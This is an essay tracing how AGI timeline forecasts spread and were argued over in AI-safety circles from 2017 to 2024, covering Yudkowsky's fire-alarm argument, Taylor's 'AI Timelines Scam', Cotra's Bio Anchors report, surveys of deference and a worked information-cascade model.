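Over the next few days Mowshowitz looked for an explanation. Perhaps these people were only now recognizing the danger, or were making too much of one event, or were really upset about Donald Trump. He also wondered whether people who had worried about AI for years were used to being much more alarmed than the public. If so, they might have grown more alarmed to keep that gap when celebrities such as Elon Musk became worried, and gone too far. He eventually decided that recent events justified shorter timelines, and that people's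 earlier estimates had been too long. But he also thought they had overreacted, and that the reaction was "largely an information cascade".

Mowshowitz was there and felt the alarm himself, so he is a good witness to the mood. His account is weaker evidence for the cascade, because he gives no names or dates and doesn't trace who persuaded whom. The meeting's confidentiality rule prevented him from identifying anyone. Still, the format of the conversation makes his suspicion plausible. When people in a circle describe their fear, it spreads quickly, and a listener can't easily tell whether four frightened people have four separate reasons for it. The same unconference included a "double crux" on timelines, an exercise in which two people who disagree look for a claim that would change both their minds. Mowshowitz learned a good deal about AI from that exercise.

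### What had happened in AI

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. A few years earlier, some people had expected such a win to take another decade or more. In December 2015, three months before the match, Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded OpenAI with pledges of a billion dollars.

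A researcher who looked into the question at the time later called the episode "the Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017" and attributed it partly to a couple of leading machine-learning researchers who worked on safety. They had begun to argue that larger versions of existing systems would reach AGI in about five years. Many others, including close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy, thought ten to twenty years more likely.

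That year, eight staff members at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve showing the probability that AGI would have arrived by each future year. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. These estimates are better evidence than a general mood, because nobody saw the others' curves while drawing their own. But the eight were colleagues and had presumably discussed the subject before, so the five answers between 2032 and 2035 may not be independent. Those years were also 15 to 18 years away, close to the wait that Armstrong and Sotala had found to be common in older predictions.

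### Why nobody would sound an alarm

Social pressure may have made estimates earlier in that San Francisco room, but Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it was making them later elsewhere. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) linked to his essay on the subject, published that month. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) soon referred donors to the essay to learn about the institute's new views.

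Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. When students sat in groups of three, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Each person looks calm while checking whether anyone else is worried, so everyone sees other people looking calm.

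A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. This works even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. Yudkowsky argued that AGI would never have an equivalent. There might be signs like smoke, perhaps including AlphaGo, whose methods seemed fairly general, but somebody could always reply that Go had turned out to be easier than people thought, as chess had.

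Yudkowsky did not expect researchers to provide the alarm either. In 1901, two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people about to succeed could be so wrong, people further from the work were less likely to see it coming. Yudkowsky also thought researchers judged the distance to AGI by how hard their work felt with current tools, although a graduate student could now do in a week much of what the whole field could barely do five years earlier.

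In these cases, experts were too pessimistic about something that then happened. Herbert Simon's failed forecast of 1965 was too optimistic. Yudkowsky accepted that people had also said "fifty years" when it was true. But he argued that being right and being wrong feel the same at the time, which makes any confident date suspect, including an early one. He thought it was rarely possible to predict the date of such an invention more than a year or two ahead.

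One reader illustrated this with a 20-sided die that is rolled until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 rolls immediately before the 1 comes up. If AGI depends on a breakthrough that has the same small chance of coming in any year, an honest forecaster may give the same waiting time every year until it arrives. So researchers who have been saying "twenty years" for decades are not necessarily making excuses.

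Yudkowsky's evidence for social pressure came partly from a conference panel where most of the well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively answered. One said unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said scoring 80% or 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns. Within months, a new system had reached about 70% on that test. Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists had said AGI was far off to dampen hype and please the audience.

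Yudkowsky's other evidence was the gap between the forecasts for occupations and tasks in Grace and colleagues' survey, which was 77 years in an earlier edition. He thought this happens when people can't estimate something but know which answer sounds respectable. A reader suggested a more mundane explanation. The people asked about occupations had already given dates for four specific jobs and for one they expected AI to automate especially late, so they may have felt obliged to give an even later date for "all occupations".

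For anyone studying status, the most useful part of the essay is a thought experiment about a person who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years and feels too uncertain to act. If that person would stop hesitating once everyone else gave the same probability and agreed on what to do about it, uncertainty about the date wasn't the reason for the hesitation.

### Reasons kept private

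In the next two years it became harder to find out why people had changed their minds. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research, under which most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them. According to Clark (2018), in *Import AI 122*, the staff wanted to concentrate on research without having to justify their intuitions to a wide audience, and they worried that some results might help other people build more capable AI. Jack Clark, the newsletter's author and OpenAI's policy director, said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the experiment was useful if only because others could see what came of it. OpenAI stated in its charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing in future.

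MIRI's policy covered research results, but some people also kept quiet about dates. In a 2025 discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that other organisations would hear that AI was important, but not that it was dangerous, and rush into it.

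Around 2019 a member of the rationalist community, drawing on remarks from at least two sources, publicly asked whether the leaders of MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley group that ran reasoning workshops, had very short timelines. Another member answered that people had spoken about timelines in "hushed tones" since about early 2017, and that many well-informed people recommended not sharing information about them. He compared the community to a herd running from a jaguar. Most of the animals haven't seen the jaguar and reasonably trust the ones in front, but in this case the ones in front would not say what they had seen. He found this strange in a community that had published its reasoning about AI for over a decade, and believed the people keeping the secrets had thought too little about the downsides.

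A predicted date based on secret reasons can give people a good deal of status, because those who know the reasons belong to an inner circle and everyone else can only choose whether to defer to them. The advisers may not have been seeking status, though. Their stated worry was sensible, and someone who really had dangerous information would behave in much the same way.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

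In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam". She began by describing an AI organisation, which she did not name. It held that AGI would probably come within twenty years, that many of the reasons were secret, and that revealing them would help people build AGI even sooner. When she told a colleague about this position, he called it "a really good lie", because nobody could disprove it. Taylor then described several pressures that she believed made people's estimates too short.

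Taylor first argued that a project gets more money if its leaders say that success is near. Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that he could simulate a human brain by 2019, and the European Union put about 1.3 billion euros into the Human Brain Project, which she considered a failure.

Fear of a rival also attracts money. In 1982 Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers. American companies responded by forming a research consortium in Texas, and the US Defense Department started a large programme. Japan's project missed most of its ambitious goals. By 1992 some American computer scientists were privately telling the New York Times that colleagues may have exaggerated the Japanese threat to get more government support. Taylor had heard a similar argument about AI risk: somebody careless will build AGI soon, so we must build it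 first and plan in private. She argued that this fear, if exaggerated, serves to justify both the race and its budget.

Taylor also thought that AI researchers punished critics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said that after he attacked the field in 1965, colleagues at MIT who worked on AI did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. Her recent example was Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had long argued that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, could not reason. When Marcus repeated this in 2018, several researchers told him to offer a solution or to make his case at academic conferences instead of in magazines. Taylor argued that if critics must propose a better way to build AGI, every acceptable criticism becomes another reason to expect AGI.

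Secrecy also made this harder to correct. Someone with a good reputation in AI safety had discouraged Taylor from writing about the technical arguments at all, arguing that making people think about them might bring AGI closer.

She said that people were "being duped into believing a lie", and that the lie was a major one if, as one survey had found, 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years. But she thought most people were mostly deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying. She did not claim that deep learning was unimportant, that AGI was certainly more than twenty years away, or that nobody could have private evidence of it, though she thought that unlikely.

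### The replies

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex and later helped write *AI 2027*, replied that he could have written an equally persuasive essay "proving" a bias towards long timelines, or towards Democrats or Republicans. Anyone can find examples of people with a motive to believe something, whether or not there is an overall bias, so finding them isn't evidence of one. He suggested surveying AI researchers about which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing, which would at least allow a comparison of the pressures towards short and long timelines.

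Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic. But most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked for nonprofits, and many of those Taylor criticised were professors. Another commenter thought Alexander was too easy on nonprofits and universities, because they sell advice and "This technology is powerful and dangerous, and you need our guidance" is an excellent advertisement for it.

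Others described pressures in the opposite direction. One wrote that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, and that colleagues associated short ones with hype. Older researchers remembered the "AI winters", when inflated promises had led to funding cuts, and a later date sounded more scientific. Yudkowsky had described this fear of looking foolish two years earlier. A person who says that AGI is very far away but that ordinary AI will transform business can also claim to be doing important work without having to think about catastrophe.

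Some of Marcus's critics objected to how Taylor had treated them. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton said that she had quoted him slightly out of context, and that he was considerably more sceptical of AGI in the near future than Marcus was. Yann LeCun, another of the critics, was already telling audiences that truly intelligent machines were very far off. The critics' complaint was largely that Marcus was claiming credit for a point many of them accepted. Taylor added a correction to her essay but maintained that their rules for criticism helped short timelines survive, whatever they personally believed. I find this hard to accept, since the researchers enforcing these supposed rules were publicly saying that timelines were long.

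Some people who sounded as if they believed AGI was near may have been planning for that case rather than predicting it. If AGI comes in ten years, fewer people will have had time to work on safety than if it comes in fifty, so each extra year of work is worth more in the ten-year case. Someone who thinks AGI is probably distant can therefore reasonably work as though it were close. One reader accepted this argument but wanted people to estimate the probabilities before weighing the stakes, because otherwise they tend to treat the date they are planning for as their forecast.

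Several people defended secrecy, arguing that a physicist in the 1930s who thought an atomic bomb was possible had good reason not to explain why. But a commenter pointed out that people could publish their probabilities, and say roughly how much of their reasoning they were withholding, without revealing the dangerous part. Another commenter gave the example of the American Space Shuttle. The official claim that it would save money did not make sense, so Soviet planners wrongly assumed that the Americans had a good secret reason for it and built their own.

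The word "scam" caused a separate argument. Alexander objected to calling honest reports of biased reasoning "scams" or "lies", and wrote a post called "Against Lie Inflation". According to *Notes on Honesty*, he worried that if "lying" also covers sloppy thinking, people lose a precise way to talk about deliberate deception. Taylor replied that Bernie Madoff ran a pyramid scheme whether or not he was fully conscious of lying to people.

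### What a biased motive proves

Taylor conceded that there was also pressure towards mainstream opinions, including medium and long timelines, but said this did not cancel the pressures she had found. She doubted that she could honestly have written an equally convincing essay about the other side, and said a court does not refuse to hear a case because somebody could argue the opposite. This is a fair defence of writing about one kind of bias, but it doesn't show which way the biases point overall. Her conclusion that people were being duped required evidence of that overall direction, and further evidence as well.

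Even a proven bias towards short dates would not show that the dates were wrong. Suppose that 90 out of 100 experts will say AGI is near if it is, and that 60 will say so even if it is far away, because that brings in grants. A listener who starts at even odds and hears one of these experts, chosen at random, say "near" should raise the probability that AGI is near to 90/(90 + 60), or 60%. If the grants were so tempting that 90 experts would say "near" in either case, the listener should stay at 50%, because the statement would not be evidence either way.

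Taylor needed a technical argument to show that short timelines were wrong, beyond showing that people had a motive to promote them. She said she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical case for short timelines convincing. She mostly left that argument to Marcus, but a preliminary document discussed in the comments gave a 99% probability that human-level AI would need more than 10,000 times as many simulated lifetimes of training as AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, had needed games of Go. The two sides could argue about this estimate without discussing anyone's motives. One commenter put the probability nearer 50% and could not see where the 10,000 came from.

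### Twenty years, seen from 2026

Taylor's colleague described the claim that AGI would probably arrive within twenty years as a good lie. The twenty years end in 2039, and the claim looks much stronger now than it did to sceptics in 2019. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and by 2026 they could often complete very large programming tasks whose results are easy to check. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as an example of somebody with long timelines. Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

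One participant in the 2019 argument returned to the comments six years later to say that they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical impact, and that AI's boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives. A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* observed that superforecasters, people with unusually good records on other questions, also badly underestimated AI progress in the 2020s.

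In 2019 outsiders couldn't tell whether an organisation that kept its reasons secret had strong evidence or had frightened itself, and what happened later doesn't settle the question. The researchers who argued in 2017 that AGI was about five years away were right that scale was important but wrong about the date, since AGI had not arrived by the end of 2022.

Yudkowsky's doubts about forecasting have held up better than his guess that people would feel able to say AGI was ten years away only very shortly before it arrived, once the signs were blatant. In Berkeley in 2026, Toner's estimate of five to ten years sounded cautious. Unless AGI is about to arrive, the embarrassment Yudkowsky described wore off earlier than he expected, at least among people who attend AGI conferences.

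## 2020 to 2022: a few published estimates and the many who borrowed them

In 2019, people argued about short timelines without being able to see the reasoning behind them. In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted a forecast on LessWrong with its reasoning and computer model attached. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she invited criticism and asked people not to share the main graphics on Facebook or Twitter, because many of the inputs were unsettled and the conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's official view. In a survey two years later about whose timelines people deferred to, respondents named Cotra most often.

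### Counting the computation in a brain

Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI system that would amount to transformative AI if run in many copies. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, had taken about 10²³ FLOP.

Nobody knew how much computation a transformative model would need. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and used the computation that went into making it as a guide. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains the different ways she counted that computation. These are the "biological anchors" that gave her report its usual name, Bio Anchors.

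The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons, assuming that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. For three more anchors, Cotra supposed that the model would compute about as fast as a brain and estimated how much training a neural network of that size would need. The amount depends on the "horizon length", roughly how much experience the model needs to go through before a change can be judged better or worse. Cotra used a short range (up to about 17 minutes), a medium one (up to about 12 days) and a long one (up to about 32 years). The genome anchor is similar to the long one, but the network has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

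| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Far more than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

The highest central estimate is ten trillion times the lowest. The weights are Cotra's judgement of how plausible each anchor is.

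Cotra then projected when a developer could pay for that much computation. She expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Combining the two parts gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The 50% point fell in 2052, but she rounded her median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

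### A report to start from

Part of the report's authority came from the organisation behind it. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander (2022) put Open Philanthropy's funds at $20 billion and guessed that this was most of the money in AI safety, so people had a practical interest in what its researchers believed. AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, discussed the report at length in its May 2021 episode *Forecasting Transformative AI*, and over the years more than a hundred posts and comments linked to Cotra's announcement.

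The *Draft report on AI timelines* was also a good framework for an argument. Whenever people asked one reader about timelines, the reader first asked whether they had read Cotra's report. If so, they discussed why she might have overestimated the computation needed. If not, the reader explained the report, because "all discussion of AI timelines should begin there". The reader compared it to a climate model, and thought people who disagreed should change the inputs instead of averaging Cotra's answer with answers from other methods.

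Two people can use the report like this to find out what they disagree about, but not if they have only heard "2050", as was probably true of many people. The report ran to over 200 pages with its appendices. Epoch AI suspected that few people had read it all, but also that it had strongly influenced many safety researchers.

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022). Anyone who still said "2050" out of deference to her was now quoting a date she no longer held. One reason for the change was that she now thought AI able to do most AI research would be enough, a less demanding threshold than before, because such AI could soon produce the rest. She said her changes came largely from further thought and conversations, rather than from events in the world.

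### "An unknown key does not open an unknown lock"

Yudkowsky thought the whole method was worthless. In 2021 he set out his objection as a dialogue with a series of forecasters, beginning with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec had estimated that a brain performs 10 trillion operations per second and predicted human-level AI around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind needs at each level of knowledge, and that Moravec had a good graph of the first but knew almost nothing about the other two.

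Cotra had tried to fill that gap with biology. Yudkowsky replied that brains and computers use computation too differently for the comparison to help. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when a computer can draw 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how each uses computation, so comparing the two on computation seems more reasonable than it is.

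Yudkowsky also argued that an estimate that assumes today's methods will usually be too high, because people find methods that need less computation and rarely forget them. In about 2006 he had seen somebody calculate that evolution needed about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain and conclude that AGI was far away. Researchers later found a way to train AI that took much less computation than imitating evolution, though Yudkowsky did not claim to have foreseen which method they would find. Cotra allowed for better algorithms, so they disagreed partly about whether a steady rate of improvement could account for methods that nobody had invented yet.

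Yudkowsky's most quotable point was that Cotra's 2020 report, with its median of 2050, fit the writer Charles Platt's joke that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. The match is a good reason to be suspicious of the estimate but not much of an argument against it. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky has Open Philanthropy reply that the same method would also have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years. If that is right, the thirty-year gap was a coincidence.

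A participant in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* defended the report as a bad way to predict timelines, but better than all the others. The participant said that similar comparisons between natural and artificial devices had worked tolerably in a few cases where people knew the answer, but admitted that the evidence was thin and that the idea was odd, since evolution and engineers work so differently.

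### Which number was wrong

By 2026, Cotra's median of 2050 looked much too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) found that she had been fairly close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper. Her large mistake was expecting better algorithms to make each unit of computation about 30% more useful every year, when the real figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, she projected that the effective computation available for training would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

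Suppose a transformative model needs a trillion times the effective computation of GPT-3, which is about what Alexander had in mind. Developers would reach that level in about 22 years if effective computation grew 3.6-fold a year, and in fewer than 12 if it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's own date was later than this calculation suggests, partly because she expected growth to slow. John Crox, who reviewed a later version of her model, put the newer figures into it and got 2030.

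Cotra had based her figure for algorithms mainly on one study of programs that classify images. Between 2012 and 2019, the computation needed to match a well-known program called AlexNet fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score. Algorithms turned out to improve faster on hard problems than on easy ones, and AlexNet's task had become easy. Her caution made the error worse but didn't cause most of it, since even halving every 16 months is an improvement of only about 70% a year.

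Cotra had written in the report that she had studied this input least. The blogger Nostalgebraist emphasized that admission, and in 2022 a reader of her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* asked whether she still assumed a doubling every two and a half years, having heard that newer data suggested one year. People could find the weak input years before the retrospective, but only if they had looked at the inputs and not just borrowed the date.

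Alexander thought Yudkowsky had been right about the date but Cotra's method had held up well, since AI had improved mostly through more computation and measurably better algorithms. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) takes Yudkowsky's side on the method too. If someone multiplies five rough guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But this works only if every guess has some connection to reality, and a calculation dominated by nematodes suggested that some of Cotra's did not. Averaging six anchors does not help if the method that produced them is unsound. The essay adds that AI also improved because companies let models compute for longer before answering, the kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about. Alexander considered this change too small to explain Cotra's error.

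A reader of Alexander's retrospective suggested instead that social pressure had settled the answer in advance. If Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, in the reader's view, she might have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, because there was only one suitable study. The reader answered that she did have freedom, because she had found several other ways to shorten her timelines in 2022. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* made a similar accusation against organisations in general, saying that they tend to give such a task to somebody who will sincerely reach a conclusion that doesn't shock them.

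Nobody in these exchanges produced evidence about how Cotra chose her numbers, and her openness about the weakest one counts against the accusation. Critics of Bio Anchors suspected pressure towards later dates, whereas Taylor had accused people in 2019 of shortening their timelines to attract money and attention. The critics thought a respectable funder in 2020 wanted an answer that was early enough to matter but late enough to sound sane. If both they and Taylor were right, the direction of the pressure depended on where a person worked.

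### "The same ten people"

In October 2022 Sam Clarke wrote that it had become fashionable to ask people about their timelines and to have an answer. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022), he suspected that only a small fraction of those answering had formed an independent view. Others treated the answers as independent anyway, although all the community's knowledge might come from about ten people. Mistaking borrowed estimates for independent ones would make people too confident, and it could lead friends who talked mostly to one another to settle on similar dates without a good reason.

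Clarke proposed that people say where their date comes from, and that anyone who asks for a date also ask how the other person arrived at it. Instead of "median 2040", someone might say that they defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it most. Another might say that they spent half an hour putting their own numbers into her model and got 2030, but don't know whether they accept its assumptions. A third might admit that they have no view and don't know whom to trust.

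A commenter objected to the word "fashionable", arguing that people ask about timelines because they are choosing careers or wondering whether AI should be their top priority, and that nobody calls it fashionable to ask about the risk of nuclear war. The objection is fair, but a question can be both useful and fashionable, and Clarke's remedy would help either way.

Clarke and a colleague, McCaffary, ran a survey at Kokotajlo's suggestion to find out whom people deferred to on AI timelines. Anyone who saw the announcement could take part, and 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum did. Clarke and McCaffary asked them whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. Respondents could name themselves if they relied on their own independent impression.

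*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that respondents named themselves and Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano (a researcher on AI alignment), Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky (a co-founder of Open Philanthropy), each named at least about twice as often as anyone lower on the list. Clarke and McCaffary also tried a weighted count, with three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. The order changed slightly, but the same two answers stayed at the top and the same four people came next.

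Clarke and McCaffary thought that some of these few sources relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so they also grouped the answers. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bio Anchors report in an Open Philanthropy group, Yudkowsky and MIRI in another, and Kokotajlo in a category of his own. On this view, someone who checked Cotra's date against Karnofsky's may have gotten a less independent second opinion than they thought.

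The survey has several weaknesses:

- The respondents chose to take part, so they may not resemble other users of the two forums, let alone everyone who makes decisions based on timelines.
- They ranked their sources but did not say how much weight each one had. Somebody who relied almost wholly on Cotra and somebody who slightly preferred her would look the same.
- People may have disagreed about how much work turns deference into an independent impression.

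One reader was surprised by how many survey respondents had named themselves, and suggested that such people were keener to respond because "it's cool to say you have inside views". Another thought this could happen even in an anonymous survey, since people may not want to admit to themselves that they have no view of their own, and suggested that the survey really showed whom people *claim* to defer to. One person admitted they had probably been too eager to claim an inside view. In fact they were confused, had some disagreements with other people's methods, and had picked up beliefs from a group they spent time with. Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had "trickled down" to them, though they would have given both dates less weight if they had been seeing them for the first time.

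If these readers are right, the survey understates how much people deferred. It also provides unusually direct evidence that status mattered, but people earned that status by reasoning independently, whether their estimates were early or late.

### Why twenty answers can be worth only two

An information cascade can start even if everybody is honest and reasons well. Suppose timelines are either short or long, and the two are equally likely at first. Each person has private evidence that points to the truth two times in three. People announce their answers one after another, hearing the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. Each person gives whichever answer is more likely, and follows their own evidence if there is a tie.

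Evidence for "short" therefore doubles the odds of short timelines, and evidence for "long" halves them. Here are four invented people, the first two with evidence for "short" and the others with evidence for "long":

| Speaker | Odds of short from earlier answers | Own evidence | Odds after combining them | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 to 1 | Short | 2 to 1 | "Short" |
| Ben | 2 to 1 | Short | 4 to 1 | "Short" |
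| Chloe | 4 to 1 | Long | 2 to 1 | "Short" |
| Dev | 4 to 1 | Long | 2 to 1 | "Short" |

The others can learn something from Ben's answer. If his evidence had pointed to "long", it would have cancelled Ana's answer, and he would have followed his own evidence and said "long". Chloe would have said "short" whatever her evidence was, so the others learn nothing from her answer. Dev is therefore in the same position as Chloe, and so is everyone after him. When twenty people have said "short", the odds are still only 4 to 1, or 80%, because the last eighteen answers added no information.

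If these twenty people had announced their evidence instead, typically about 13 pieces would have pointed to the truth and 7 away from it, which gives odds of 64 to 1. In the cascade, the group settles on the wrong answer one time in five, however many people join in. The agreement is also fragile, because the odds would return to even if the next two people said that their own evidence pointed to "long", despite the twenty earlier answers. This is the strongest argument for Clarke's proposal that people announce their evidence.

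Real discussion differs from the model in several ways, some of which make a cascade less likely. People usually give a year, so someone whose evidence points to a later date can move from 2035 to 2038 and show others that they have learned something. People also explain their reasons, and everyone can reconsider when new AI systems come out. Some people also have better private evidence than others. Cotra had worked on her report for over a year, so the community may lose very little when someone who has never studied the question copies her.

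Chloe and Dev know the order in which people spoke and correctly ignore the answers that add no information, whereas somebody at a party may count twenty answers as twenty separate pieces of evidence. The speakers' own evidence may also overlap, if they have all read the same post. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines* pointed out that a person who hears "AI is so many years away, for these technical reasons" may think they are judging the reasons when they are trusting the speaker. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments.

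Another commenter there had seen something like a cascade in 2018. More than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would very soon reach a certain level of ability, and explained that many smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter talked to a couple of those trusted people, who were also repeating what others had told them, and the claim turned out to come from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen people's agreement was therefore worth about as much as one person's opinion, but Hassabis was well placed to know, and the prediction came true about a year later.

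### An alarm withdrawn within days

In early April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a large language model, and other researchers showed language models helping to direct robots. Within days, *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), a post by a LessWrong user, called on the leaders of effective altruism to tell everyone that timelines were short. The user saw more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, though the post's first version had said "quite likely" and two to five years. The user wanted the movement to switch to persuading AI researchers to support limits on computing power, and wondered whether Karnofsky was the right person to raise the alarm.

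The user thought that people who could judge the new papers should do so. In a comment on the fire-alarm post, they advised everyone else not to change their minds much, except in response to "the number of other people who agree". In the model above, people behave this way once a cascade has begun. The advice would work only if those other people had judged the papers independently.

Many readers were also upset by the week's news, but they still questioned the post. One feared that the movement would give up its credibility and its ability to think carefully, when the post contained no plan. Another found it slightly upsetting that people were already measuring progress in weeks. Someone asked whether the announcements had coincided because of a conference deadline. Another reader pointed out that forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had barely moved. When the user claimed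 that nobody would lose credibility by raising the alarm too early, a commenter answered that "crying wolf is always a thing". Somebody mentioned that Karnofsky had a conflict of interest because his wife was the president of Anthropic.

On 10 April, in response to the criticism, the user withdrew the call, described the post as rash, and explained that it had expressed exasperation. They did not withdraw the probability, which was reasonable, since most of the critics had objected to the plan. The critics could read the claim, look at the evidence and reply in public, unlike the people in the frightened 2017 conversation in San Francisco.

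Some people shortened their estimates for technical reasons, not only because others had. One commenter described how their own estimate had changed over fifteen years and gave a technical reason for each change. They first expected AGI in 60 to 90 years, then in 40 to 60 after AlphaGo, and in 15 to 30 after GPT-2, an early language model. By 2022 they gave an 80% chance that it was 2 to 15 years away. AI researchers in general had changed their estimates much less. A survey published later that year gave a median of 2059 for human-level AI, only two years earlier than the 2016 edition had.

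Three years after the retraction, another commenter wrote that the post had been right, that its critics had been wrong, and that the movement should have started talking publicly about short timelines in 2022. ChatGPT's release that November did make the user's excitement look less eccentric. But the forecast covers April 2025 to April 2029, and the user never defined "extremely dangerous". A critic had complained at the time that the post named no event that could prove it wrong, so people may still be arguing about it after 2029.

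## 2022 to 2024: the question becomes an opening line at San Francisco parties

In October 2022, Sam Clarke told readers of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum that asking about timelines had become fashionable. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month. In March 2024, *Among the AI Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024) described the habit to the New Yorker's general audience. It reported on dinners held by the Berkeley researcher Katja Grace. "What are your timelines?" and "What's your p(doom)?" were ways to open a conversation at these dinners.

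Grace has collected AI forecasts for years, so her guests could be expected to discuss them. Her dinners show that the question had become a social routine among people who study AI risk. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the Bay Area, especially San Francisco, where a different and richer crowd was gathering.

### Cerebral Valley

In January 2023 Amber Yang, of the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, coined the name "Cerebral Valley" for a part of central San Francisco that many young people in AI were moving to. The name is a pun on Hayes Valley, a neighbourhood there. A local reporter later pointed out that the group houses where they met were in nearby Alamo Square and the Lower Haight.

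The economics blogger Noah Smith went to the AI subculture's parties. In *AI Techies!* (2023), he estimated that the subculture had "perhaps a few thousand people", even on the broadest definition. Besides AI workers, it included founders of other startups, junior investors, and some amateur artists and philosophers, the philosophers mostly from effective altruism. The night before he wrote the post, Smith had been to a cyberpunk costume party at a group house. Guests who got tired of dancing could visit a room called the "Church of GPT" and talk to a language model playing a sarcastic god.

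Money had brought many of these people together. Cryptocurrency had crashed, ChatGPT had amazed the public, and one investor told Smith that every deal he now saw involved generative AI. Parties let people enjoy their youth while meeting the investors, employers and engineers they needed. Smith found this a little distancing, since a stranger might become a lifelong friend or your company's next investor. He had also heard of a house that tried to admit only AI researchers (not engineers) and second-time founders who had made money from their first startup. The attempt failed because too few such people were young enough to want to live in a group house.

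The members of that house were trying to sort people by job and past success. Smith doesn't mention anyone asking about timelines or sorting people by them. He lists beliefs that were standard in the subculture: the AI boom was just beginning, AI would replace most human work, it might be malign, and making it friendly to humans was crucial. He wrote that any of these might be true, but that they gave people "a sense of purpose, uniqueness, and specialness" either way. This is close to calling the beliefs a social currency, although none of them includes a date.

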